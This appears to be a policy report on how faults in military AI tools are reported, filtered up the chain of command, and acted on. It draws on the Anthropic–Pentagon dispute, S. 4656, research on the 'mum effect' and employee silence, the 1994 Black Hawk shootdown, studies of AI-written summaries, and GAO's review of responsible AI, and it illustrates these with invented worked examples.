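Anthropic says that it supported most military work and openly explained why it kept two limits. It argued that current AI was not suitable for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In its view, the Pentagon could have bought another model if it disliked those terms. Instead, the Pentagon used a law meant to protect military systems from sabotage, and barred its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. In a later petition to the court, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility.

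The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon relied on two laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude. The government had less to prove in Washington because the law in that case refers to manipulation by any person, while the law in the California case refers to sabotage by an adversary.

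On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that it would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

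Neither of Anthropic's objections would clearly be a reportable incident under S. 4656. The objection to mass surveillance would apply even if the model made no mistakes. The objection to autonomous weapons depends partly on how often the model picks the wrong target, which testers could measure. A supplier that has such test results should report them whatever it thinks about the ethics, and the Pentagon should look at them even if it suspects the supplier of bargaining.

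Section 6 of S. 4656 would deal with the disagreement differently, by having Congress set limits close to Anthropic's. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to track or profile people in the United States, and from developing or using autonomous weapons, with exceptions for purposes such as cyber defence and supervised defences against incoming attacks. This would answer the Pentagon's complaint about companies making policy, although the department might dislike the limits just as much.

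### The effect on other suppliers

Other companies may have decided after this dispute to keep their concerns to themselves, but there is little public evidence of this. The eight companies' May agreements are for "lawful operational use", which is consistent with suppliers giving up restrictions under pressure, but some of them may never have wanted restrictions. The agreements also do not show whether those companies report faults, and nobody has published a count of suppliers' reports before and after March 2026.

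The other material is mostly argument. Anthropic has told the court that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, but Anthropic is a party to the case. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, whose members study how people work with machines, wrote in *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) that the punishment "encourages inappropriate risks". Its statement cites research on the unreliability of AI but none on how suppliers reacted to the dispute. The California ruling is evidence that the Pentagon retaliated against one company, but it is not evidence that other companies changed their behaviour.

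The rest is conjecture, though some of it is plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier with a $200 million contract sees a 2 per cent chance that it will lose the contract if it voluntarily reports a fault. Its expected loss from reporting is $4 million, so silence may look cheaper. A legal duty to report changes this if it makes hiding a fault riskier than admitting it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the Pentagon finds out and cancels the contract, the expected loss from silence is $20 million. Companies also have reputations to protect and engineers who don't want to help kill civilians, so many would report faults even without a legal duty.

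Anthropic's exclusion may have little effect on ordinary fault reports, because the Pentagon excluded the company after it refused a contract term, not after it reported a defect. The appeals court's majority was worried about hidden manipulation, so a supplier that openly reports every fault and change might seem safer to keep.

The warnings most likely to be removed from a company's report are probably those that combine a fault with a limit on use. "The model is not reliable enough to fire without a person checking" may rest on the same tests as "The model misreads one image in fifty", but after this dispute it sounds like a refusal rather than a test result. Commanders badly need to hear about such limits, but a company's lawyers now have a reason to take them out.

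S. 4656 could make this worse because of who would receive the reports. Emil Michael, the under secretary who would get the first reports, played a leading role on the Pentagon's side of the dispute. Copies would go to the contracting officer, who helps decide whether the supplier keeps its work. Both need to know about serious faults, but a supplier would speak more freely if the report went first to a testing or safety office with no role in negotiating contracts.

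## How information is filtered on its way up

Filtering is the loss, softening or delay of information as it passes from one level to the next. A supplier's lawyers may remove mention of an awkward limitation in its product before a report reaches the Pentagon, and other people go on editing the report once it is inside the armed forces. Filtering doesn't require bad intentions, since a staff officer with thirty items and ten minutes to brief the commander has to leave most of them out.

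### One warning at five levels

In this invented example, the analyst's warning about the lorries goes up the chain of command.

| Writer | What the next person reads |
|---|---|
| Analyst | The launcher tool marked four civilian lorries as launchers in two days, all in dust and all since the update. Second images caught them. Nobody should rely on the tool in dust. |
| Head of the intelligence section | The launcher tool has made some errors in dust since the update. Analysts are catching them. |
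| Brigade commander | Minor accuracy problems with the launcher tool in poor visibility, under control. |
| Division commander | Targeting software working well, with minor problems under control. |
| Land commander | A green box on a slide. |

By the time the warning leaves the division, it reads as good news, although each version is a fair summary of the one before it and nobody has lied. The section head left out the lorries and the advice not to rely on the tool. The brigade commander then left out the update, which is the fact an engineer would most want to know.

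The table shows two forms of filtering. Softening turns "errors" into "minor problems", while summarising removes detail, sometimes without changing the tone. A warning can also fail to reach the commander at all, if the analyst never reports the lorries or a superior never passes the report on. Delay is harder to recognise because it often looks like prudence. A section head who waits for a fifth lorry before telling the commander may send a complete and accurate warning a week too late.

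Flooding hides important information without anyone removing anything, because a unit sends so many trivial reports that the reader misses the one that matters. Someone could do this on purpose, but the usual cause is a rule that requires a report on everything. The alerts about old intelligence that commanders bypassed before the Minab strike may have had this problem.

### Useful summaries and harmful ones

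Generals need summaries, because receiving every analyst's notes would not make them better informed. A summary is useful if the recipient would make the same decision after reading the full version. It can omit the colour of the lorries but must keep the words "since the update", because a reader who sees them might ask the programme office to restore the previous version.

The person writing the summary has to guess what decisions other people could make. A section head knows what the brigade commander can do about the tool, but may never have spoken to the programme office. Facts that matter only outside the chain of command are therefore among the easiest to lose. Attaching the original report helps a great deal, because a reader who has doubts can check it.

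It also matters whether the errors all go in the same direction. A general who read forty summaries would get roughly the right picture if some made the tool look worse than it was and others made it look better, but reading more of them doesn't help if nearly all of them make it look better.

### A simple model of the losses

Five people, from the section head up to the combatant commander, have to pass on the analyst's warning for it to reach the secretary of defense. If each of them passes on a warning with probability 0.8, it would reach the secretary with probability 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. About two in three warnings would be lost, even though nobody in the chain is especially secretive.

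A separate route through a safety officer and a specialist office, each of which passes on 70 per cent of warnings, would succeed 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time. Both routes would fail with probability 0.67 × 0.51, or about 34 per cent, so at least one report would arrive about 66 per cent of the time. To do as well without the second route, each of the five people in the original chain would have to pass on 92 per cent of warnings instead of 80.

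The calculation assumes that the command route and the second route fail independently. The gain is smaller if some of the same people are on both routes, as in the table, where the second route still succeeds 49 per cent of the time overall.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one report arrives |
|---|---|
| Command route alone | 33% |
| Two routes with nobody in common | 66% |
| Two routes that both start with the section head | 62% |
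| Two routes that share the section head and the brigade and division commanders | 50% |

Two reporting routes that share one person deliver almost as many warnings as separate routes if that person is reasonably reliable, but far fewer if that person often fails to pass warnings on. If the section head passes on only one warning in five, two routes that both start with the section head deliver about 15 per cent of warnings, while a route that avoids the section head raises the figure to 53 per cent.

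Every route also depends on the analyst. If the analyst reports only half the time, the two separate routes together deliver 33 per cent of warnings, no better than the command route alone with an analyst who always reports. Routes can also share people in less visible ways. For example, an official in the specialist office may ring the division commander to ask whether the report is worth pursuing, which gives the commander a say over both routes.

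The 80 per cent figure is invented, and in a real headquarters the probability would vary with the warning. A warning about deaths will get through more often than one about lorries that nobody hit. The model also assumes that a warning either arrives or doesn't, but many arrive reduced to a green box on a status report.

### Experiments on passing on bad news

In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser ran one of the first tests of people's reluctance to pass on bad news, which they called the "mum effect". According to *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984), an experimenter came in while a volunteer was working on a dummy task and announced that another participant, who was absent, should ring home for some good news or some bad news. The absent participant, played by an actor, then arrived.

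Of the 36 volunteers, 35 mentioned that there was a message. When the news was good, 82 per cent also told the actor that it was good. When it was bad, only 26 per cent said so, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Most volunteers with bad news softened it by mentioning the message but leaving out the bad part.

In a 1972 follow-up, also described by Head and colleagues, volunteers took a call with news for one of two people in a waiting room, then met one of the two. When they met the person the news was for, all of them passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. Of those who met the other person, 85 per cent explained what the call was about. People were reluctant mainly to tell the person whom the news would hurt. This favours specialist offices, because an analyst may find it easier to describe a bad update to a stranger than to a commander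 who has just used the tool for 200 strikes.

Later tests have mostly found the same effect. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark and that the friend then asked about it. Among the 309 students whose answers he analysed, reluctance to share the mark averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email made no difference. The students' reluctance was much more closely associated with a fear of distressing the friend than with a fear of blame.

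A 1979 field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, measured what people actually did rather than what they imagined they would do. The researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if someone had lost them, and counted how many came back. People returned fewer cards with bad news than with good news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

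None of these people was a soldier reporting to a superior. None had a duty to pass on the news either, and such a duty may change the result. In their own experiment, Head and colleagues told students playing middle managers to pass budget decisions to their subordinates, and the students chose to deliver bad news face to face more often than by telephone or memo. But they were passing the news down the hierarchy, where the messenger has less to fear than when reporting to a superior.

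### Silence at work

Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that strong forces in many organisations cause employees in general to withhold information about problems. The paper presents a theoretical model and no measurements. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) then tested part of the idea in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* by interviewing 40 full-time employees in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising. They recruited the employees from part-time business classes at one university.

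Thirty-four of the 40 had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses although they thought it important. The commonest topic was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, followed by problems in how the organisation worked. The interviewees gave these reasons, among others, and could give more than one:

- lack of experience or rank (32.5 per cent);
- fear of a label such as "troublemaker" (30 per cent);
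- fear of damaging a working relationship (27.5 per cent);
- a belief that speaking up would change nothing (25 per cent);
- fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion (22.5 per cent).

Laws against reprisal directly address only the last of these fears. An inspector general cannot make colleagues keep liking the analyst who complained, or make a commander take an interest in lorries.

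The 34 in 40 figure counts everyone who had kept quiet at least once, so a person who raised 99 concerns and withheld one would be included. It does not measure how often people suppress warnings. The sample was also small and made up of civilians early in their careers. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a larger survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to speak openly. Those are opinions about the organisation, and they are weak evidence of how many warnings it lost.

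Twenty-six of the 34 believed their co-workers knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. In the model, if five analysts each had an independent 50 per cent chance of reporting the lorries, at least one would report them 97 per cent of the time. But if all five have learned from each other that the section head hates complaints, the chance may be little higher than with one analyst.

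Milliken and colleagues review earlier research which found that people filter information more when they badly want promotion and do not trust their supervisor, though the results were inconsistent. In armed forces where officers must win promotion or leave, nearly all of them badly want promotion. Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021) found in *Can we talk?* that employees who felt empowered were less likely to withhold bad news or equivocate about it.

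### False reporting in the US Army

The best-known military study is *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), by two professors at the US Army War College. They held discussions with scores of officers, from captains at training bases to staff in the Pentagon and former brigade commanders. Most of the officers at first denied ever reporting anything false, but after about 20 minutes they usually began to describe "fudging" and "checking the box".

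Officers send inaccurate reports partly because they don't have time to do everything the Army requires. A 2002 study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Wong and Gerras argue that commanders could seldom admit this was impossible, so officers chose which tasks to do properly and reported that they had done the rest. One captain told higher headquarters for months that 90 per cent of his vehicles were ready, though he believed they would all break down if he was ordered to move them.

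The people who received these reports often knew they were wrong. A Pentagon staff officer said "nobody believes" the data, and others admitted they had sent in similar data when they were in units. The false reports deceive few people directly, but they make it impossible to tell a true report of 90 per cent from a false one.

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, units had to produce a "storyboard", a PowerPoint account with pictures, after every contact with the enemy and many lesser events. Some units stopped reporting contacts to avoid the work, and one captain reused old storyboards when a new incident looked similar. A rule requiring a full form for every wrong recommendation by an AI tool could easily have the same effect. Headquarters would get fewer reports, or many nearly identical ones, and could mistake either for evidence about the software.

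In the other example, officers said that American commanders gave the local forces they were training low ratings when their own unit arrived and higher ones by the time it left, which made each unit's tour look like a success. An officer whose job is to get Maven into use has a similar reason to rate it well at the end of a posting.

The officers said that troops still sent urgent reports of fighting and casualties quickly and accurately, because they knew why the reports were needed. Analysts will probably log lorries more honestly if they can see that somebody uses the logs.

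Wong and Gerras did not measure rates or pick officers at random, so their study cannot show what share of Army reports is false. It is also more than ten years old, but the problem is long-standing, since an Army War College study had already called inaccurate reporting "rampant" in 1970. Wong and Gerras recommended admitting the problem, cutting the number of requirements, and having leaders accept honest reports of 85 per cent compliance. They also suggested checking minor matters by sampling or audit instead of asking officers to sign for them, an approach that would suit AI logs well.

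### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

Information can be filtered on its way up a chain only if somebody has the job of passing it on. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The day was clear, and an American radar aircraft was controlling traffic in the no-fly zone. Scott Snook, an Army officer who became a scholar of organisations, reconstructed the case in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000).

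The helicopter crews had told the radar aircraft that they were entering the zone. One controller on board handled aircraft flying to the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. The helicopters stayed on the first controller's radio frequency after they crossed the boundary, while the fighters used the second's, so the helicopter and fighter crews could not hear each other. The helicopters were also transmitting the identification code meant for use outside the zone. The fighter pilots' schedule gave no times for helicopter flights. When the lead fighter pilot reported a radar contact, the controller replied that he saw nothing there. The fighter pilots flew past to look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and fired.

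Several people on the radar aircraft knew, or could have known, that friendly helicopters were in the area. Snook argues that each had some reason to think tracking the helicopters was someone else's job. The Army and the Air Force planned their flights largely separately, and each could assume that the other, or the radar aircraft's crew, was keeping their flights apart. A court-martial acquitted the only officer who stood trial.

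Snook calls the underlying process "practical drift". Units gradually adapt written procedures to their own work. Each change makes sense locally, but eventually the procedures no longer coordinate the units with one another. The helicopter crews' habit of staying on one frequency had caused no trouble on earlier flights. Headquarters that alter Maven to suit themselves could drift in the same way, each making sensible changes while nobody is responsible for how those changes fit together.

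The case suggests that adding recipients may not solve filtering, because each may leave action to the others. Under S. 4656, suppliers' reports would go to six offices, and each could assume that one of the other five would act. In the model, suppose that the five people on the command route know about the specialist office and so each pass on 70 per cent of warnings instead of 80. The chance that at least one report arrives falls from 66 to 58 per cent. A second route is still well worth having, but each office needs to know which part of the job it is responsible for.

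### Summaries written by AI

Officials have begun to use AI to do the summarising. At the Hudson Institute event *Winning the Innovation Competition* on 12 June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a typical use. Someone who owes Congress an annual report could load all the papers into the system and, in five hours, have it draft a report "that would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time".

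Michael was giving an example of what an employee might do, and he cited no particular report or measurement. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, slightly strengthened the claim by presenting his words as evidence that AI had already cut the time "exponentially". She also repeated an earlier remark by Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and thought it was their best in five years. The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not say which report it was.

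According to GAO figures that Rogelberg cites, the number of reports that the department owes Congress rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. If each took 200 hours and AI cut that to five, the saving would equal the work of more than 130 full-time staff. Some of the 200 hours surely goes on formatting, but staff also spend time reading the papers, noticing that two of them disagree and ringing the unit to ask why. The House bill's annual report on AI incidents would be an obvious candidate for this kind of automation, but the most important thing in the file may be the odd case that does not fit.

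When asked about hallucinations (false statements that a model invents), Michael told the Hudson Institute audience that "there's risks in everything". He pointed to training and written policies, and said he was talking about the average employee, not troops in Central Command. Hallucination is only part of the risk, because a summary with no false statements can still leave out important details, such as the lorries.

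Nobody has published a comparison of AI-written and staff-written military reports. Studies of other kinds of text give a mixed picture:

- *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found news summaries mostly accurate but often milder than the originals. Between 31 and 41 per cent of negative articles, depending on the outlet's politics, got a less negative summary. Where a summary was more negative than the article, it had largely dropped the mitigating context.
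- *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing of the original, for instance from negative to neutral, in 14.5 to 16 per cent of summaries. The changes went both ways, and models such as GPT-3.5 are now very old.
- In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), clinicians complained that AI-written notes of consultations left out critical details or discussions of surgical risk. The study reports these as themes without rates, and the researchers had an AI model draw up the list of themes, so some complaints may themselves have gone missing.

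A news article makes a milder summary harmless in most cases. In a warning, the unpleasant part is usually the point.

Summaries can also leave out doubt. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) examined a system in which AI interviews one person and answers another's questions on that person's behalf. Detail disappeared at each step, and the system presented stated facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence. In the analyst's report, this could turn "suspected" into "confirmed", or leave a commander unable to tell which it was. The same concern applies to medical diagnoses. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether clinical text keeps its expressions of doubt, includes a prompt that forbids the model to turn hedged statements into definite ones.

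Instructions of that kind can affect how accurately a message is passed on. An earlier experiment passed a message along a chain of 15 AI agents and found that it stayed accurate. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) pointed out that the experimenters had told the agents to be as accurate as possible, reran the chain with and without that instruction, and attributed the accuracy to the instruction. A staff officer who asks for "one positive paragraph for the general" is also giving an instruction that could affect accuracy.

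*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models from two providers on handing over work to a successor, and every model lost some information. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when the model wrote each summary from the original record. The models were passing on what they had learned from a task rather than reporting a fault, but a chain of command also summarises summaries at every level and could easily adopt the same remedy. Michael's example of loading all the papers would be fairly safe from this loss if the papers were the analysts' own reports, but much less safe if they were each headquarters' summary of those reports.

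AI could also make the two routes in the model less independent. If the brigade, the division and the specialist office all use the same AI model on GenAI.mil to shorten their reports, a phrase that it tends to drop may disappear from both routes. Human staffs have different habits, so they are less likely to all drop the same phrase. But software can read all 1,000 reports in a pile when a tired officer reads 30, and it can search them for every mention of a lorry. It is probably safer to use AI to find the reports that a person should read than to replace those reports with summaries.

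### Three remedies

Leaders can read the raw reports themselves without waiting for a summary. They cannot read them all, but even a small sample can reveal a problem. If 20 of the 1,000 reports in a month describe lorries marked as launchers, a commander who reads 50 at random has nearly a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one. Finding one is a reason to ask how many more there are, though it does not establish a pattern.

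A general who reads an analyst's own words may be inclined to discount them. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) describes an analysis of 2 million employee reports from 2004 to 2017, in which investigations were nearly twice as likely to uphold secondhand accounts of misconduct as firsthand ones. Managers assumed that a person passing on someone else's story was trying to help and had checked it. The reports concerned misconduct, not software, and the secondhand accounts may have been better on average. Section heads may also start tidying up the raw reports once they know that the general reads them, so the system should keep the first version and show any changes.

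**Skipping levels** reduces the number of people who can stop a warning. With two people in the chain instead of five, each still passing on 80 per cent, 64 per cent of warnings arrive, which is almost as good as adding the second route. The drawback is losing what the people in between know, such as which camera had a dirty lens. A commander can get much of the benefit without removing any posts by regularly talking to analysts two or three levels down, without their section head present. This works only if the commander takes bad news calmly, because if one analyst regrets speaking, the others will hear about it. The commander should also tell the section head afterwards what needs fixing, without naming the analyst.

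An **assigned dissenter** is someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, for example by making the case that the launcher tool is unsafe. Dissenters have less reason to fear being called troublemakers when the commander has given them this job. But colleagues may discount an argument they know is a performance. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues also found in 2001 that people in small groups came up with more original thoughts when they faced someone who really disagreed than when they faced someone playing the part.

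The dissenter can also argue only from the information that has reached the meeting. If the brigade reports "minor problems, under control", a dissenter at division can ask what the problems are but cannot know about the lorries or the update. The dissenter therefore needs access to the raw reports and permission to ring the analyst. With those, even a half-hearted dissenter may be useful, because bringing the first row of the table to the meeting matters more than arguing cleverly.

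## What the recipient of a report must be able to do

A warning that arrives intact still does no good until someone responds to it. In the lorry example, a full response has five parts.

| Part | What the recipient does | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Tells the analyst that the report has arrived and who is handling it | Someone on duty |
| Verify | Runs dusty images through the current and previous versions of the tool | The images, the logs, both versions and an engineer |
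| Decide | Chooses between a warning, a limit on use and withdrawal | Authority, or quick access to someone who has it |
| Act | Warns the 40 units and restores the previous version | A list of users and control of the software |
| Reply | Tells the analyst what was wrong and what has changed | A way to reach the analyst, even an anonymous one |

The recipient can sometimes act on a report before verifying it. Verification might take a week, while following a provisional alert to check a second image takes analysts a minute or two per launcher. The recipient should send the alert on the first day and withdraw it if the cause turns out to be a dirty lens.

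Replying to the analyst is the easiest step to forget, because by then the engineers think they have repaired the fault. But the analyst will be among the first to know if lorries keep appearing. A reply also makes the next report more likely. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, a quarter of the employees said one reason they stayed silent was that they believed speaking up would change nothing. Neither the House draft nor S. 4656 requires a reply to the person who made the report.

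The office that receives a report needs staff, technical access, and the power to suspend a system or a quick way to reach someone who has it. Without staff, nobody reads the report. If the office cannot see the logs or run the model, it has to ask the supplier whether the product is faulty. If it cannot get the tool suspended, it can only document the fault while the tool stays in use. In each case, the report serves only as a record for investigators to consult later. The accurate 2019 note about the school in Minab was a record of this kind.

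### GAO's review of responsible AI

The Pentagon already has a small office, the Responsible AI Division, whose work resembles what a recipient of AI reports would do. The division, part of the former CDAO, supports the department's efforts to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, which the department calls "Responsible AI". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how well this work was going.

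The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. A 2021 memo set out six "tenets" for applying them, and a 2022 plan followed with 64 lines of effort. The tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described them as something the department "has signaled that should be implemented", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

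GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the five main services, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. No regional command, such as Central Command, took part, so the answers come mostly from organisations that build or buy AI rather than from the headquarters running the war with Iran.

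The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which gives these results:

- Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities.
- Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four had not.
- Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.
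- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.

Almost any military AI system carries some risk in operations, so the six that found risks are not necessarily more worrying than the rest. A team that has found none may not have looked hard enough, although some of the projects were at an early stage. The three "don't know" answers matter more for reporting, because a slow decline in accuracy goes unnoticed unless somebody measures it, and these respondents could not say whether anybody would.

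Bot Mutiny relays two comments from the survey about technical access. The Marine Corps said that tools for responsible AI were not available in the classified environment, and the Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An official trying to verify the lorry fault could face both problems.

GAO warned that its findings do not represent the whole department. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher, so the survey covered fewer than 3 per cent of them. The respondents were also describing their own projects. Because the survey ended before the Pentagon issued its current AI strategy in January 2026, it cannot show the strategy's effects.

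The findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. A council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out how others were doing the same job. The council now meets again, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, so GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

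The Responsible AI Division had authority to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but in February 2026 it had filled only three. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while they restructured the office after its move to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. NPR confirmed that the department had implemented neither by 22 October, though eight days is too short a time to judge. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

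An earlier GAO recommendation is a better guide. GAO had asked the Pentagon for a timeline for identifying which staff make up its AI workforce. The department partly agreed. In August 2024 it said it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but needed more money. A year later it had given GAO no further update, and the recommendation was still open in May 2026.

The division does not run a reporting programme, so none of this shows that fault reports have gone unanswered. But the House bill would create such a programme without providing staff, and the AI office is the obvious place for it.

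### Three people and 100 reports

Suppose the programme were assigned to three people who together have 390 working hours a month after leave, training and meetings. If each report takes six hours to read, check and answer, they can clear 65 a month. If 100 arrive each month, the backlog grows by 35 a month.

After three months, the team has a backlog of 105 reports. If the team takes them in order, a new report waits about seven weeks before anyone opens it. American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, so a warning sent on the first day of a similar campaign would still be unopened when the campaign ended.

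A fourth person would slow the growth to about 13 reports a month, and a fifth would stop it. All ten authorised staff could clear more than 200 a month, leaving some capacity for a bad update that brings 40 reports in one week.

The team could also sort reports before investigating them. Spending half an hour on each of the 100 reports would take 50 hours and leave enough time to investigate 56 properly. If at least 44 of the 100 were duplicates or were caused by dirty lenses, three people could keep up. Sorting would also let them investigate a warning about a target list before a complaint about slow software. But somebody would have to dismiss reports after only half an hour, and would sometimes dismiss a real fault.

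A backlog can also disappear because analysts stop reporting, as some will if they hear nothing for two months. Once only 65 reports arrive each month, the team appears to be coping, but its figures don't show whether the software has improved or analysts have become discouraged. The House draft's annual report to Congress would count reports received. It would be more useful if it also gave the typical time to a first reply and the number of reports still open.

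### Who can pause a system

Several people and organisations can stop an AI system. Commanders can forbid their own units to use it. The command that issued the accounts can close them, and the programme office can restore an earlier version. The official who authorised the software to run on a military network can withdraw that authorisation. The supplier may be able to switch off a model it hosts, but the Pentagon does not want suppliers to do this on their own initiative, as its dispute with Anthropic made clear.

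S. 4656 would require that the people accountable for each high-consequence use of AI have the "authority and practical ability to pause, override, deactivate, or terminate" it. The words "practical ability" matter because a commander may have the authority to stop a tool and still be unable to do so. If the only switch turns off the whole platform, including the maps and the logistics data, few commanders will use it. Few will use it either if their analysts have relied on the tool for two years and can no longer search images quickly by hand.

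Other parts of the U.S. Senate bill support this ability. Before a high-consequence system enters operations, the approving official would have to ensure, "as appropriate to the application", that operators have clear procedures for shutting it down and know when they must do so. The system would also need fallback procedures for when it fails or behaves oddly, and logs good enough for an investigation. A unit could test all of this by working without the tool for one day in each exercise.

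The bill does not connect the people who can pause a system with the people who hear about its faults. A supplier's report would go to the under secretary and then to six offices, none of which is necessarily accountable for the launcher tool in the Gulf. But the department would normally have to identify the accountable decision-makers to Congress 15 days before it first deployed a category of such systems. It could easily give the same list to the analysts and the reporting offices.

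Gillibrand's bill had no co-sponsors when she announced it, and her office planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the December text of the defence bill includes any of those parts.

The House draft does not explicitly let the official who runs its reporting programme restrict a tool when a commander objects. Section 1513, on targeting software, also states that the secretary need not suspend any operation or programme while the department rewrites its policies, which could take a year. That is a reasonable transitional rule, but a tool already in use would stay in use by default.

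### When a suspension endangers troops

Suspending a faulty tool can kill people too. In another invented example, an automatic gun defends a base against drones. It stops nine in ten in automatic mode, but only six in ten if a person has to approve every shot, because people are slower. Half of the drones that get through kill one person each. After an update, the gun sometimes mistakes friendly helicopters for drones, and engineers estimate that this will kill an average of one person every two days.

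| Choice | Expected deaths on a day with 2 drones | Expected deaths on a day with 10 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the gun in automatic mode | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Have a person approve every shot | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Leave it in automatic mode and keep helicopters out of range | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Turning off the automatic mode doubles the expected deaths at ten drones a day but saves lives at two. The effect reverses at a little over three drones a day, so a person must know about both the fault and the attacks to make the right choice.

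Keeping the helicopters away is the best choice on both days, but people debating whether to suspend the gun could easily overlook it. It isn't always possible, since the base may need helicopters to evacuate the wounded. But recipients usually have options between doing nothing and switching a system off. For example, they could forbid the launcher tool only in dust, or require two analysts to check every launcher it finds. To design such a limit, they have to know what triggers the fault, which is another reason to give them engineers and logs.

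The commander on the base should make the immediate decision, because the next attack may be minutes away. Over a longer period, it could work for a specialist office to order a restriction that the commander can override for 24 hours by recording a reason. Commanders in a long campaign might renew the override every day out of habit, so each renewal should go to their superior and the specialist office.

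S. 4656 partly covers this case. It would still allow supervised defensive weapons, but their operators must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The bill does not define what level of damage is unacceptable when stopping the weapon would also lead to deaths.

### The argument for speed

An officer could accept all of this and still think that reporting duties do more harm than good. On this view, AI helps troops find threats sooner, so troops die each month they go without it. Reporting duties slow adoption through forms, reviews and suspensions, and an enemy without such duties will gain an advantage. The officer would therefore want the armed forces to field AI quickly and accept some faults.

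Much of this argument comes from the Pentagon's AI strategy, a memorandum of 9 January 2026, although it does not discuss fault reports. The Department of War (2026) declares that "speed wins" and judges that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI. It wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. In a speech that month, Hegseth said such barriers "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

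Delay can kill. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently asked for more than 1,000 vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make these vehicles its top purchasing priority until May 2007, and its inspector general later found that Marine Corps staff had failed to act on the request in time. This case supports the argument for speed, but the delay happened because the people who received the request did not respond to it. An office that answers reports quickly would help with that problem as well.

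**A duty to report faults delays adoption less than a review before a tool enters service**, because it applies mainly once the troops have the tool. Reporting takes some of their time and may lead to a suspension. It may also delay adoption indirectly, since Wiley warned that suppliers might be slower to share unfinished models. The need for speed is still a much stronger argument against testing than against reporting. A commander who wants to field a tool after less testing needs fault reports more, because more of the faults will first appear in use.

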